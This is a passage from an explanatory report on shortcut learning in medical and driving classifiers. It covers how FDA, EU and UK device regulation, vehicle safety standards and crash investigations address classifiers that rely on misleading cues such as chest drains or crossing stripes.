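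Before release, the hospital should decide who can suspend the classifier and on what grounds. Input alarms are common and often harmless, so most should lead to an investigation while use continues. Suspension is justified when a labelled sample shows that sensitivity has fallen below the agreed limit, or when a known dangerous cue has changed and the hospital cannot check the consequences quickly. A sharp drop in the share of X-rays with drains would meet the second condition. The hospital should also suspend use if monitoring fails and staff cannot restore it soon.

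Suspending a classifier has risks too, especially if radiologists have come to depend on it to sort urgent cases. A hospital therefore needs a tested way to work without it. The hospital may only need to restrict the classifier, for example to the wards where it passed its silent trial. Before restoring full use, the hospital should run another silent trial of the corrected version on the patients for whom the earlier version failed.

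## What medical device regulators require

Hospitals often have to trust a regulator's judgement of a classifier, because few could repeat all the tests described so far. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require evidence that a medical device works acceptably for its stated purpose. None of them has a general rule requiring manufacturers to show which features a classifier relies on. But some of their requirements on data, patient groups and documentation could expose a shortcut, depending on how strictly reviewers apply them.

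### Clearance by comparison with an existing device

Most AI devices enter the US market through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A classifier's predicate can be a device without AI, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

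Two other routes are more demanding than 510(k). De Novo is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. When the FDA authorises one, it can set "special controls", which later devices of the same type must also meet. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires the manufacturer to provide independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. Of the 691 AI devices covered by *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

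Comparing a new device with its predicate only on overall performance can miss a shortcut that both devices use. Suppose the predicate is the hypothetical chest-drain classifier described earlier, which has an overall sensitivity of 0.88 but performs poorly on untreated patients. A new classifier with the same weakness and the same overall sensitivity would look equivalent. A reviewer who asked for separate results for treated and untreated patients would find the problem, but the manufacturer could reply that the predicate is no better.

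The FDA clears some devices with little clinical evidence. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that manufacturers reported a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of AI devices for orthopaedic surgery, a retrospective analysis for 68.6% and no clinical testing for 22.8%. For the last group, they relied on technical or clinical similarity to a predicate device. That may be reasonable for a tool that measures angles on an X-ray, but it is much weaker support for a classifier that detects fractures.

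The evidence manufacturers report often omits information a reader would need to look for shortcuts. In the sample of 691 devices, the locations of the study sites were available for 18.4%, patients' demographic characteristics for 4.5% and some assessment of bias for 8.7%. The FDA may have received more detail than it published, but a hospital choosing between products has only the published information.

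### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance is its most detailed account of what a manufacturer should submit for an AI device. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months. Even a final version would not be binding, because FDA guidance only recommends ways to meet the law. But manufacturers have a practical reason to follow it, since reviewers can ask for more information before they clear a device.

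The FDA recognises the problem of shortcuts, warning that models rely on correlations that "may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action". It also notes that a model can learn features peculiar to a scanner, a hospital or a group of patients. Its examples include a set of skin images in which the melanomas were photographed with a ruler, and a dataset in which the same instrument produced all the images of diseased patients. It adds that false correlations that lead to correct predictions may be particularly hard to identify if the test data have the same confounders as the training data.

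The FDA recommends that manufacturers generally collect test data from different sites than the development data, and that they keep the test data from the model's developers. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected the data, what equipment they used and how they established the correct diagnosis. They should set their criteria for success before testing and explain any difference between the version they tested and the one they plan to sell. For tools that help clinicians interpret medical images, the main evidence is usually a study comparing clinicians' performance with and without the device.

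The draft also recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, site, equipment and "other relevant confounding factors". A reviewer could use that last phrase to ask about chest drains. But unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in it, which may be too few for a statistically reliable result.

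A study with too few cases of one kind may not show whether a classifier is dangerously less sensitive to them. If a study includes 20 collapsed lungs without a drain and the classifier detects 12, its sensitivity for these cases is 0.60, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.81. The manufacturer could say that the result is compatible with a sensitivity of 0.80. With 246 such cases and the same sensitivity, the interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.66, which excludes 0.80.

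The table applies the main recommendations to the chest-drain classifier.

| Recommendation | What it could reveal about reliance on drains |
|---|---|
| Test data from other sites | Little, if most of the collapsed lungs there also have drains |
| Results by subgroup | The gap in performance, if someone treats the drain as a confounding factor and there are enough cases |
| Tests of robustness to foreseeable changes in the input | Reliance on drains, if the changes include fewer patients with drains and not just blur or noise |
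| Description of the model and its training | How developers built the network, but not which features it learned |
| Monitoring after release | A change in the mix of patients, if the plan tracks drains |

In the fourth row, the FDA's draft recommends describing the model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one, including its architecture, features, loss function and training settings. Someone could follow that description exactly and not know that the resulting network, like the first, relied on drains. The draft's sections on model description and validation do not recommend showing what the output depends on, for example by editing suspected cues.

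The draft's advice on monitoring covers changes in patients, inputs and users' behaviour, and plans for correcting problems. However, the FDA generally requires a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission only if a special control for that type of device calls for one. A De Novo decision can create such a control, and a plan can be a condition of premarket approval. Manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions whichever route they use.

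### Changes authorised in advance

Manufacturers of AI devices often want to retrain them, but a major change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In August 2025, the FDA issued its final guidance on getting planned changes authorised in advance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they might have. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

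This could speed up repairs. A manufacturer that expected to add X-rays of untreated patients to its training data could include the retraining and the tests in its plan. But the same procedure could let a retrained classifier learn a new shortcut without another FDA review, so the tests in the plan are very important.

For example, suppose a plan requires only that overall sensitivity does not fall. Retraining raises the chest-drain classifier's sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.97 for cases with a drain and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.55 for cases without one. With drains in 80% of cases, overall sensitivity rises from 0.880 to 0.886. The update passes even though the updated classifier misses more untreated patients. A plan with a separate minimum for cases without drains could have blocked the update.

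### Generative AI devices

No medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. In August 2026, the FDA invited comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. It set out its ideas in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which it stressed is neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

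The discussion paper sorts the functions of these devices by risk, based on how much the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Riskier functions could need more evidence, but Covington points out that the FDA has not yet described how much evidence each risk level would require, or how the levels correspond to its existing device classes.

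The FDA is also considering evaluating these devices somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes two stages, benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The tests would apply to the finished device, not just the underlying foundation model. The FDA is considering a new approach because a generative model may have too many possible inputs and outputs for testing a representative sample to be practical. The second stage could range from a limited analysis of past cases to a full silent trial, according to Digital Health Insights.

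Examinations suit doctors partly because examiners can assume a great deal about how people read X-rays. They cannot assume the same about a model, because a text-only model beat the multimodal models on a chest X-ray benchmark. A competency test for a device would therefore need controls, such as missing and swapped images, before a good score could count as evidence that the device reads images.

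The paper also discusses accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would be risky for shortcuts, because monitoring is slow to detect missed cases. Another idea is that developers of foundation models could voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA, and device manufacturers could cite it with permission. This could help manufacturers learn about shortcuts their products have inherited, such as PubMedCLIP's reliance on text annotations.

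The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is strong when a classifier has learned a shortcut from its training data, because a hospital cannot inspect that data, but it is weaker when a hospital moves a classifier to a department for which nobody tested it.

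Industry's main concern is that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, gives this warning in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports using the two kinds of risk to decide how much evidence to require, but wants the FDA to refine them.

### How many devices have evidence on patient outcomes

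FDA clearance does not require proof that a device improves patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tried to count the devices with such evidence. They searched the FDA's public summaries of all 1,357 AI devices authorised up to 5 December 2025 for trial registrations, then looked for publications linked to those trials.

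| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial counted as evaluating patient outcomes only if its main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to function. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect result, and three measured the process of care, such as efficiency. Only nine reported any results by subgroup. Radiology had three trials for 1,059 products.

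These numbers are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues could not open every FDA summary in full, and they did not systematically search for unregistered studies. Their method could also miss trials started after a device was cleared. It likely missed MASAI, a large randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden, which tested a product that the FDA has also cleared. They cite MASAI, but their breakdown of the 34 trials lists none that took place in a single country outside the US. However, the 34 trials described as prospective may include some that were not, since the paper's own table classifies four of them as retrospective.

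The study by Abulibdeh and colleagues shows that doctors and hospitals usually cannot look up whether an AI device has improved patients' health. Its count does not show that the other 1,354 devices are unsafe or untested. Many were tested for accuracy on stored images, and the FDA may hold evidence it has not published. Death rates would also be a poor measure for software that outlines an organ or sharpens an image. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether AI devices have less evidence than other devices, because they had no comparison group of devices that do not use AI.

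More outcome trials would not necessarily expose shortcuts, because an average benefit can hide failures in a small group. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. If 2% of patients had a collapsed lung and a fifth of those had not been treated with a chest drain, the first study would include about two untreated patients and the second about eight. They also propose planning subgroup analyses in advance, but this would help only if the studies recruited enough patients from the relevant subgroups.

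### The European Union

In the EU, a medical classifier comes under both the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 and the AI Act of 2024. The Regulation requires a clinical evaluation and surveillance after sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually also needs an assessment by an independent organisation, known as a notified body. Under the AI Act as originally adopted, a device that needs such an assessment because of its AI is "high-risk", and its manufacturer has further duties.

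| AI Act duty | What the manufacturer has to do | Bearing on the decision strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | Record where the data came from, use sufficiently representative data and examine them for biases that could affect health or safety | Could expose a cue linked to the label, if the examination looks for one |
| Documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Describe the system's general logic, design choices and testing | Comes closest to a requirement, but a description of the design might satisfy it |
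| Transparency (Article 13) | Give users the information they need to interpret the output, including accuracy and known limitations | Covers explanations of the output only "where applicable" |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias and override it | Relies on people noticing errors |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and resilience to errors | Concerns performance |

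A manufacturer can breach the data duty even if its classifier performs well on held-out images. A notified body that applied the duty strictly could ask whether the hospital or the scanner alone predicts the label. The Act does not prescribe that check, so whether assessors make it depends largely on technical standards and their own knowledge.

The transparency duty does not give people a right to know how a classifier decides. A manufacturer could meet it by stating the accuracy, describing the intended patients and supplying a heatmap, without establishing whether the heatmap reflects how the model decides. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only for a separate list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. It does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.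 The human oversight duty is also weaker protection than it sounds, because clinicians in experiments often accepted wrong outputs.

The original Act would have applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending regulation postponed the rules in 2026, and the binding dates are in the current consolidated text.

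In December 2025, the Commission also proposed a larger change as part of a revision of the device rules. It would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the high-risk duties would then no longer apply to devices directly, and the EU would have to write equivalent requirements into device law. Supporters argue that this would spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. However, it could weaken or delay the duty to examine data for bias, which is the most useful duty for finding shortcuts. Where the duties do not yet apply, manufacturers must still comply with the Medical Device Regulation, whose main test is whether clinical evidence supports their claims about safety and performance.

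### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The 2002 regulations are older than modern AI and do not require manufacturers to show how a classifier decides. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to reform them, partly because they put many software products in the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance.

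The MHRA has come closer than the FDA to treating the decision strategy as a separate regulatory problem. Its software reform programme includes a project, Glass Box, on how far people can interpret AI devices. It also runs the AI Airlock, in which companies test products under supervision to show the regulator where its rules fall short. One of the first products was the monitoring platform later tried on stored chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. Neither project requires other manufacturers to explain or test a decision strategy.

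Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. The MHRA then set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. In October 2026, British and American officials were still discussing efforts to write rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. For now, a British hospital cannot assume a legally marketed classifier has passed a test for shortcuts.

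### Should regulators require an explanation?

The case for requiring evidence about the decision strategy is that a classifier relying on a shortcut can pass held-out tests and even external validation. Its performance then depends on circumstances that nobody has identified, so nobody knows which changes would make it unsafe. The strongest example is the asthma rule in the pneumonia project. Researchers found the rule by inspecting a readable model, and further testing on similar records would only have confirmed it.

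In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued against requiring explanations, because current methods do not reliably explain individual decisions. They knew that classifiers can rely on shortcuts, since Oakden-Rayner had also led the study of chest drains. But a heatmap does not show what about an area mattered, so a doctor may assume that the model noticed what a doctor would, and trust the model more than is justified.

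Some researchers recommend thorough internal and external validation instead of requiring explanations. Doctors already use some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. These researchers argue that a regulator that insists on an explanation could reject a classifier that saves lives and approve a worse one with more persuasive visual explanations.

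The earlier experiments with planted cues support the criticism of heatmaps. A rule requiring every manufacturer to submit heatmaps would be easy to satisfy but would protect few patients.

The comparison with drugs is less convincing as a defence of current practice. Manufacturers usually have to show that a new drug has a benefit in large randomised trials, while most AI devices reach the US market by comparison with a predicate, often on the basis of stored images. Meeting the drug standard would require far more evidence than manufacturers of classifiers provide now. A classifier can also lose the cue it relies on when a hospital replaces its scanner or someone changes a file format. A drug's effects can vary between patients, but these changes don't alter its chemistry.

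Defenders of validation can reasonably reply that present standards are too low and demand prospective tests in every important setting, with enough patients in each group. If a classifier detects collapsed lungs equally well in patients with and without chest drains, both in emergency departments and on wards, it may not matter much how it does so.

But someone has to choose those groups, and a list based on obvious factors, such as age, sex and hospital, would leave out patients with chest drains. Whoever chooses the groups so needs some idea of what the model might be relying on. Explanation methods can help identify this, and Ghassemi and colleagues accepted that they can be useful for developing and auditing models. The two sides therefore disagree less about research than about what a manufacturer should have to prove and what a doctor should see.

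### A rule based on named cues

A regulator could avoid the choice between unreliable explanations and overall test scores by requiring tests on named cues. For each type of device, it would publish a list of cues known to have misled similar classifiers. For software that detects collapsed lungs, the list might include chest drains, text markers, portable scanners and the hospital itself. The manufacturer would then have to:

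- report sensitivity without each cue and specificity with it, at the cutoff intended for clinical use
- add or remove the cue in real images, where this is feasible, and report how many decisions change
- look for further cues in its own data and model, and report what it found
- state any remaining weakness in the instructions for users.

This rule would answer the main objection to explanations, because it relies on the classifier's measured behaviour rather than on how someone interprets a heatmap. It would also provide some of the evidence about the decision strategy that ordinary validation leaves out. Much of the rule could fit into existing law. The FDA could make such tests a special control for a type of device, and the draft guidance already mentions confounding factors. European regulators could include these tests in technical standards.

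The rule would require more patients than many current studies have. The earlier calculation, for example, called for 246 cases without the cue. Small companies might struggle to find that many cases of untreated collapsed lung, which would favour large competitors or delay useful products. A regulator could reduce this burden by supporting a shared test collection, kept secret from developers so that they could not tune classifiers to it. The regulator could also base the number of cases on risk, requiring fewer for a tool that only suggests a second look than for one that decides which X-rays wait.

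A more serious objection is that manufacturers would concentrate on the listed cues. A classifier that no longer relied on drains might rely instead on the heart monitor wires that often appear in the same images, and the manufacturer could advertise that the classifier had passed the official test. Requiring a search for other cues would help, but a company has little incentive to search hard for reasons not to sell its product, so an independent laboratory could do the search instead. Hospitals and researchers could report new cues, and the regulator could add them to the list, much as it updates safety warnings for drugs.

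If the rule applied only to new submissions, a classifier already on sale could still serve as a predicate without ever having been tested on the listed cues. A manufacturer could then argue that its new product was equivalent to the older one even if both did badly on untreated patients. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require every new device to reach a minimum result on cases without the cue, regardless of how its predicate performs.

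## How safety is argued for vehicles, aircraft and other machines

Engineers who build cars, aircraft and industrial machines also have to judge whether a classifier is safe. They often make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their methods were developed for machines whose parts break and whose software contains mistakes, but a classifier that relies on a shortcut may have neither problem.

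### Working as built, but relying on the wrong cue

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard on its severity (up to 3), how often the situation arises, called exposure (up to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm, called controllability (up to 3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table for combining these ratings, which is equivalent to adding the numbers. A total of 10 leads to the strictest safety level, D, while 9, 8 and 7 lead to C, B and A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

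Engineers work out how each part of a machine could fail and add protection, such as a second processor that checks the first. Suppose a network has learned to recognise pedestrians partly by the painted stripes of a crossing, and it misses someone who crosses the road elsewhere. The processor has done the arithmetic correctly and the software has run the network as designed, so a second processor running the same network would miss the pedestrian too.

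A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers foreseeable misuse and functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what a system can do even when nothing is broken. The key term in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) is the triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off a reaction contributing to dangerous behaviour.

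| Term in ISO 21448 | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The network relies on the stripes |
| Triggering condition | Someone crosses where there are no stripes, or snow covers them |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake |
| Acceptance criterion | The car hits no more pedestrians per kilometre than careful human drivers do |
| Validation target | A set number of test crossings with no more than an agreed number of misses |

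Looking for triggering conditions is much the same as asking when a cue will be absent or misleading. However, engineers usually start from conditions they expect to be difficult, such as rain, fog and low sun. Missing paint is difficult only for a network that has learned to rely on paint, so engineers might not list it.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show how the two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same function. In their example, a feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, and a network classifies which roads are suitable. If the network wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. The analysis under ISO 26262 required only quality management, because the driver remains responsible for the car. The analysis under ISO 21448 rated both severity and controllability at 2,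 so engineers have to assess the remaining risk. The example is hypothetical, and nobody measured how often such a network makes this mistake.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Safety cases commonly separate claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as facts such as test results, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. AMLAS, guidance that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, applies this approach to machine learning in six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

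*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) gives a requirement that can be the starting point for a claim. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under a defined set of conditions. At 50 km/h, the car would reach the crossing in 3.6 seconds. The table develops this requirement into a fragment of a safety case, using invented numbers.

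| Part of the safety case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 50 metres, the detector finds at least 97% of pedestrians on or near a crossing |
| Evidence | It found 9,755 of 10,000 pedestrians (97.6%) in recordings not used for training |
| Argument | The recordings resemble the roads where the car will drive, so the result should hold there |
| Objection | The detector may rely on the stripes, which were visible for 9,500 of the pedestrians |
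| Test | Report results with and without visible stripes, then edit the stripes in and out of the same scenes |

Suppose the detector found 9,405 of the 9,500 pedestrians near visible stripes (99%) but only 350 of the other 500 (70%), who were at crossings with worn or hidden paint. The overall result would still meet the claim. To answer the objection, the developers would need to meet a minimum detection rate at crossings without visible stripes and show that editing the paint in the images changes few decisions. If they expect to find 97% of the pedestrians at these crossings and want a margin of error of two percentage points, they need a sample of about 280 pedestrians. These should come from separate encounters, because successive frames of the same person are not independent.

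Another weakness of the claim is that it covers only crossings. A detector that relies on stripes could meet it at almost every crossing and still miss people on the rest of the road, so the developers need a separate requirement for pedestrians away from crossings.

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from a crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for pedestrians outside crossings. This was the designers' omission, but a shortcut learned by a network leads to the same gap in protection.

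A developer could test every condition on a long list and still miss the gap if the list leaves out the relevant conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a systematic way to list the conditions in which a requirement must hold, based on factors that can degrade a camera's image, such as a scratched lens or low light. They sort these factors into five types, which have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 possible combinations. That gives 252 situations if engineers consider one type at a time, or about 81 million if they combine all five. None of these situations involves missing stripes, because the list covers the camera and not the road.

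Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover much of an AI system's behaviour only after training. They are mainly concerned with generative systems, whose suppliers may also change a model without the user's control. A car maker can avoid such changes by freezing a pedestrian detector at the tested version. But nobody specified the detector's decision strategy, so a safety case still needs evidence about it. The developer who writes the case also has an interest in its conclusion, so someone else should look for objections.

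### Shortcuts in driving and robot perception

Patel and Jung tested whether a safety limit that a car detector meets in one condition also holds in another. They used groups of separately trained networks to detect cars in lidar data, which record distances by laser. The detectors discarded any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Patel and Jung chose each threshold to limit the average share of wrong detections among those kept, using data from nearby cars or clear weather, then applied it unchanged to distant cars or rain.

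When they treated each frame as independent, the limit no longer held after some of these changes, including those to far distance and rain. In rain, the AUC for separating correct from wrong detections did not fall, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have missed the problem. Thresholds that met the limit in the new condition also rejected most of the correct detections. A detector can meet a limit on wrong detections by reporting almost nothing, so Patel and Jung also require the share of correct detections that it keeps.

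Frames from one drive are not really independent, however, and when the researchers counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two public datasets was large enough to settle the question. If every recording were free of wrong detections, the number n needed to show that the average share is at most α, with 95% confidence, would follow from

(1 − α)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 1%, this means 299 separate recordings in rain alone. The study is good evidence that results do not automatically carry over to new conditions, but it does not show that the detector relied on a shortcut. Distant cars reflect fewer laser points, so the detector has less real evidence.

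Research on robots comes closer to showing one. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained four general-purpose robot models on simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and making coffee, with 500 demonstrations of each. These models turn camera images and instructions into movements, so they are not classifiers, but they can also learn to depend on irrelevant parts of a scene. The researchers then placed three to five unrelated objects on the tabletop. They also trained versions with an extra penalty for attending to areas irrelevant to the task. The table shows average success rates over four of the eight tasks.

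| Model | Familiar scene | Unrelated objects added | Unrelated objects added, trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 84% | 45% | 74% |
| OpenVLA | 69% | 36% | 59% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 88% | 54% | 81% |
| Motus | 90% | 64% | 85% |

Adding unrelated objects lowered success by 27 to 39 percentage points, although the task was unchanged. The penalty restored most of the loss, which supports the idea that the models had relied on the surroundings. The attention measurements are less convincing. For π<sub>0.5</sub>, attention overlapped poorly with the relevant areas both in familiar scenes (0.170 on a scale from 0 to 1) and with the added objects (0.159), so poor overlap can hardly explain why only the scenes with added objects caused so many failures. The overlap rose above 0.9 after training with the penalty, but the penalty directly encourages this overlap.

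These experiments do not show which cue each model used. To find out, the researchers would have had to link a particular object to success in the demonstrations and then move it. Sun and colleagues note that shortcuts received little attention in robotics until recently, and there is still much less direct evidence than for chest X-rays.

### What crash investigators have found

Official investigations show what happens when perception fails on real roads. In the United States, the NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can seek recalls. The table draws on the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes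 that killed 3* (2026), and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

| System | Events under investigation | Latest known status | Possible role of perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | 2 crashes, 3 deaths | Final NTSB report, March 2026 | No braking by the system before it hit stationary cars |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | 9 crashes, 1 death | Upgraded to an engineering analysis, March 2026 | Failure to notice that glare or dust had impaired the cameras |
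| comma.ai openpilot | 5 crashes, 3 deaths | Preliminary evaluation, opened September 2026 | Possible failure to detect stopped or slow vehicles, or to respond to them |
| Avride driverless system | 16 crashes, 1 minor injury | Preliminary evaluation, opened May 2026; recall of 223 vehicles in August | Unclear, since failing to stop or yield can also result from poor planning |

A shortcut could explain some of the failures, but so could other causes. None of these findings identifies a shortcut as a known or suspected cause of a crash.

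The NTSB's account of the Ford crashes is the most detailed. In San Antonio in February 2024, a car using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, hit a stationary car at about 75 mph. The road was lit and dry, with a clear view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds of driving. In Philadelphia a week later, another Ford hit two stationary cars at 72 mph. Neither Ford had a mechanical defect, and the NTSB concluded that both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle.

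One possible reason is that engineers deliberately designed the system to discount stationary radar reflections, as they have long done in cruise control because bridges and signs produce so many of them. Another is that a network trained mostly on moving traffic treats motion as a cue for a vehicle, which would be a shortcut. Telling these apart would require testing the software itself.

The NTSB's findings centre on the drivers. It found that the San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's screen. It also found that the main cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's impairment by alcohol and probable phone use, and that excessive speed and Ford's poor integration of speed controls contributed. Its recommendations include federal performance standards, better recording of crash data and better monitoring of drivers.

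The camera that watches the driver provides the strongest evidence of reliance on an inadequate cue. The system used the direction of the driver's gaze as a sign of attention, but investigators found that it could not tell someone watching the road from someone looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Brief glances at the road also reset its warning timer. In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked ahead for a total of about one second. The engineers may have chosen gaze direction themselves, so it is only loosely a "shortcut", but it fails in the same way.

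Tesla's system relies only on cameras. NHTSA found that it often failed to recognise poor visibility, or to warn the driver, until immediately before a crash. Tesla concluded that an updated detector of poor visibility might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In some further crashes, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare removes evidence from an image, so these failures look more like a limit of the sensors than a shortcut. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

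First reports can point to the wrong cause. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). Lambert writes that, according to comma.ai, the device in one of the fatal openpilot crashes appeared to have been running third-party software.

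Outsiders often lack the data to check for a shortcut. To do so, an investigator would have to rerun the software on the original sensor data, as with a medical injury. The front camera images that the NTSB recovered from the Philadelphia crash were taken a second apart, and the car travelled about 32 metres in that time, so they are probably too sparse to reproduce what the software did. In two other fatal crashes, Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance switched on, and Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

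### Guidance on data, explanation and operating limits

Three further documents cover machine learning in more detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements the two road vehicle standards. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, calls for a safety case for autonomous products in general. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described what it calls learning assurance in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The agency began consulting on formal specifications in November 2025.

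| | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 | EASA concept paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Set safety requirements for datasets and check them throughout their use | Argue that training and test data are adequate for the intended use | Show that the data are complete and representative of the operating conditions |
| Explanation | Can support the safety argument, but no fixed method | No fixed method; the safety case has to justify trust in the learned component | Separate objectives for developers and investigators, and for users |
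| Operating limits | Identify and report inputs for which the requirements are not met | Define the limits and argue that the system stays safe when it reaches them | Define the limits and monitor whether inputs stay within them |

All three leave the choice of tests largely to the developer. A developer could satisfy much of this guidance without testing for a particular shortcut, although an assessor who suspected one would have good grounds to ask about it. Patel and Jung describe a duty in ISO/PAS 8800 to report unmet requirements. Under this duty, the developer of a detector that fails without stripes would have to tell the engineers responsible for the whole car, who could then restrict where it drives. The duty helps only if the developer has discovered the failure.

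Representative data, which the EU's AI Act also requires, can preserve a shortcut. If a dataset matches the city's roads, the stripes are as useful a cue in the dataset as they are on the roads. EASA's additional requirement that data be complete is therefore important, because it gives developers a reason to include more rare cases than they would get by chance.

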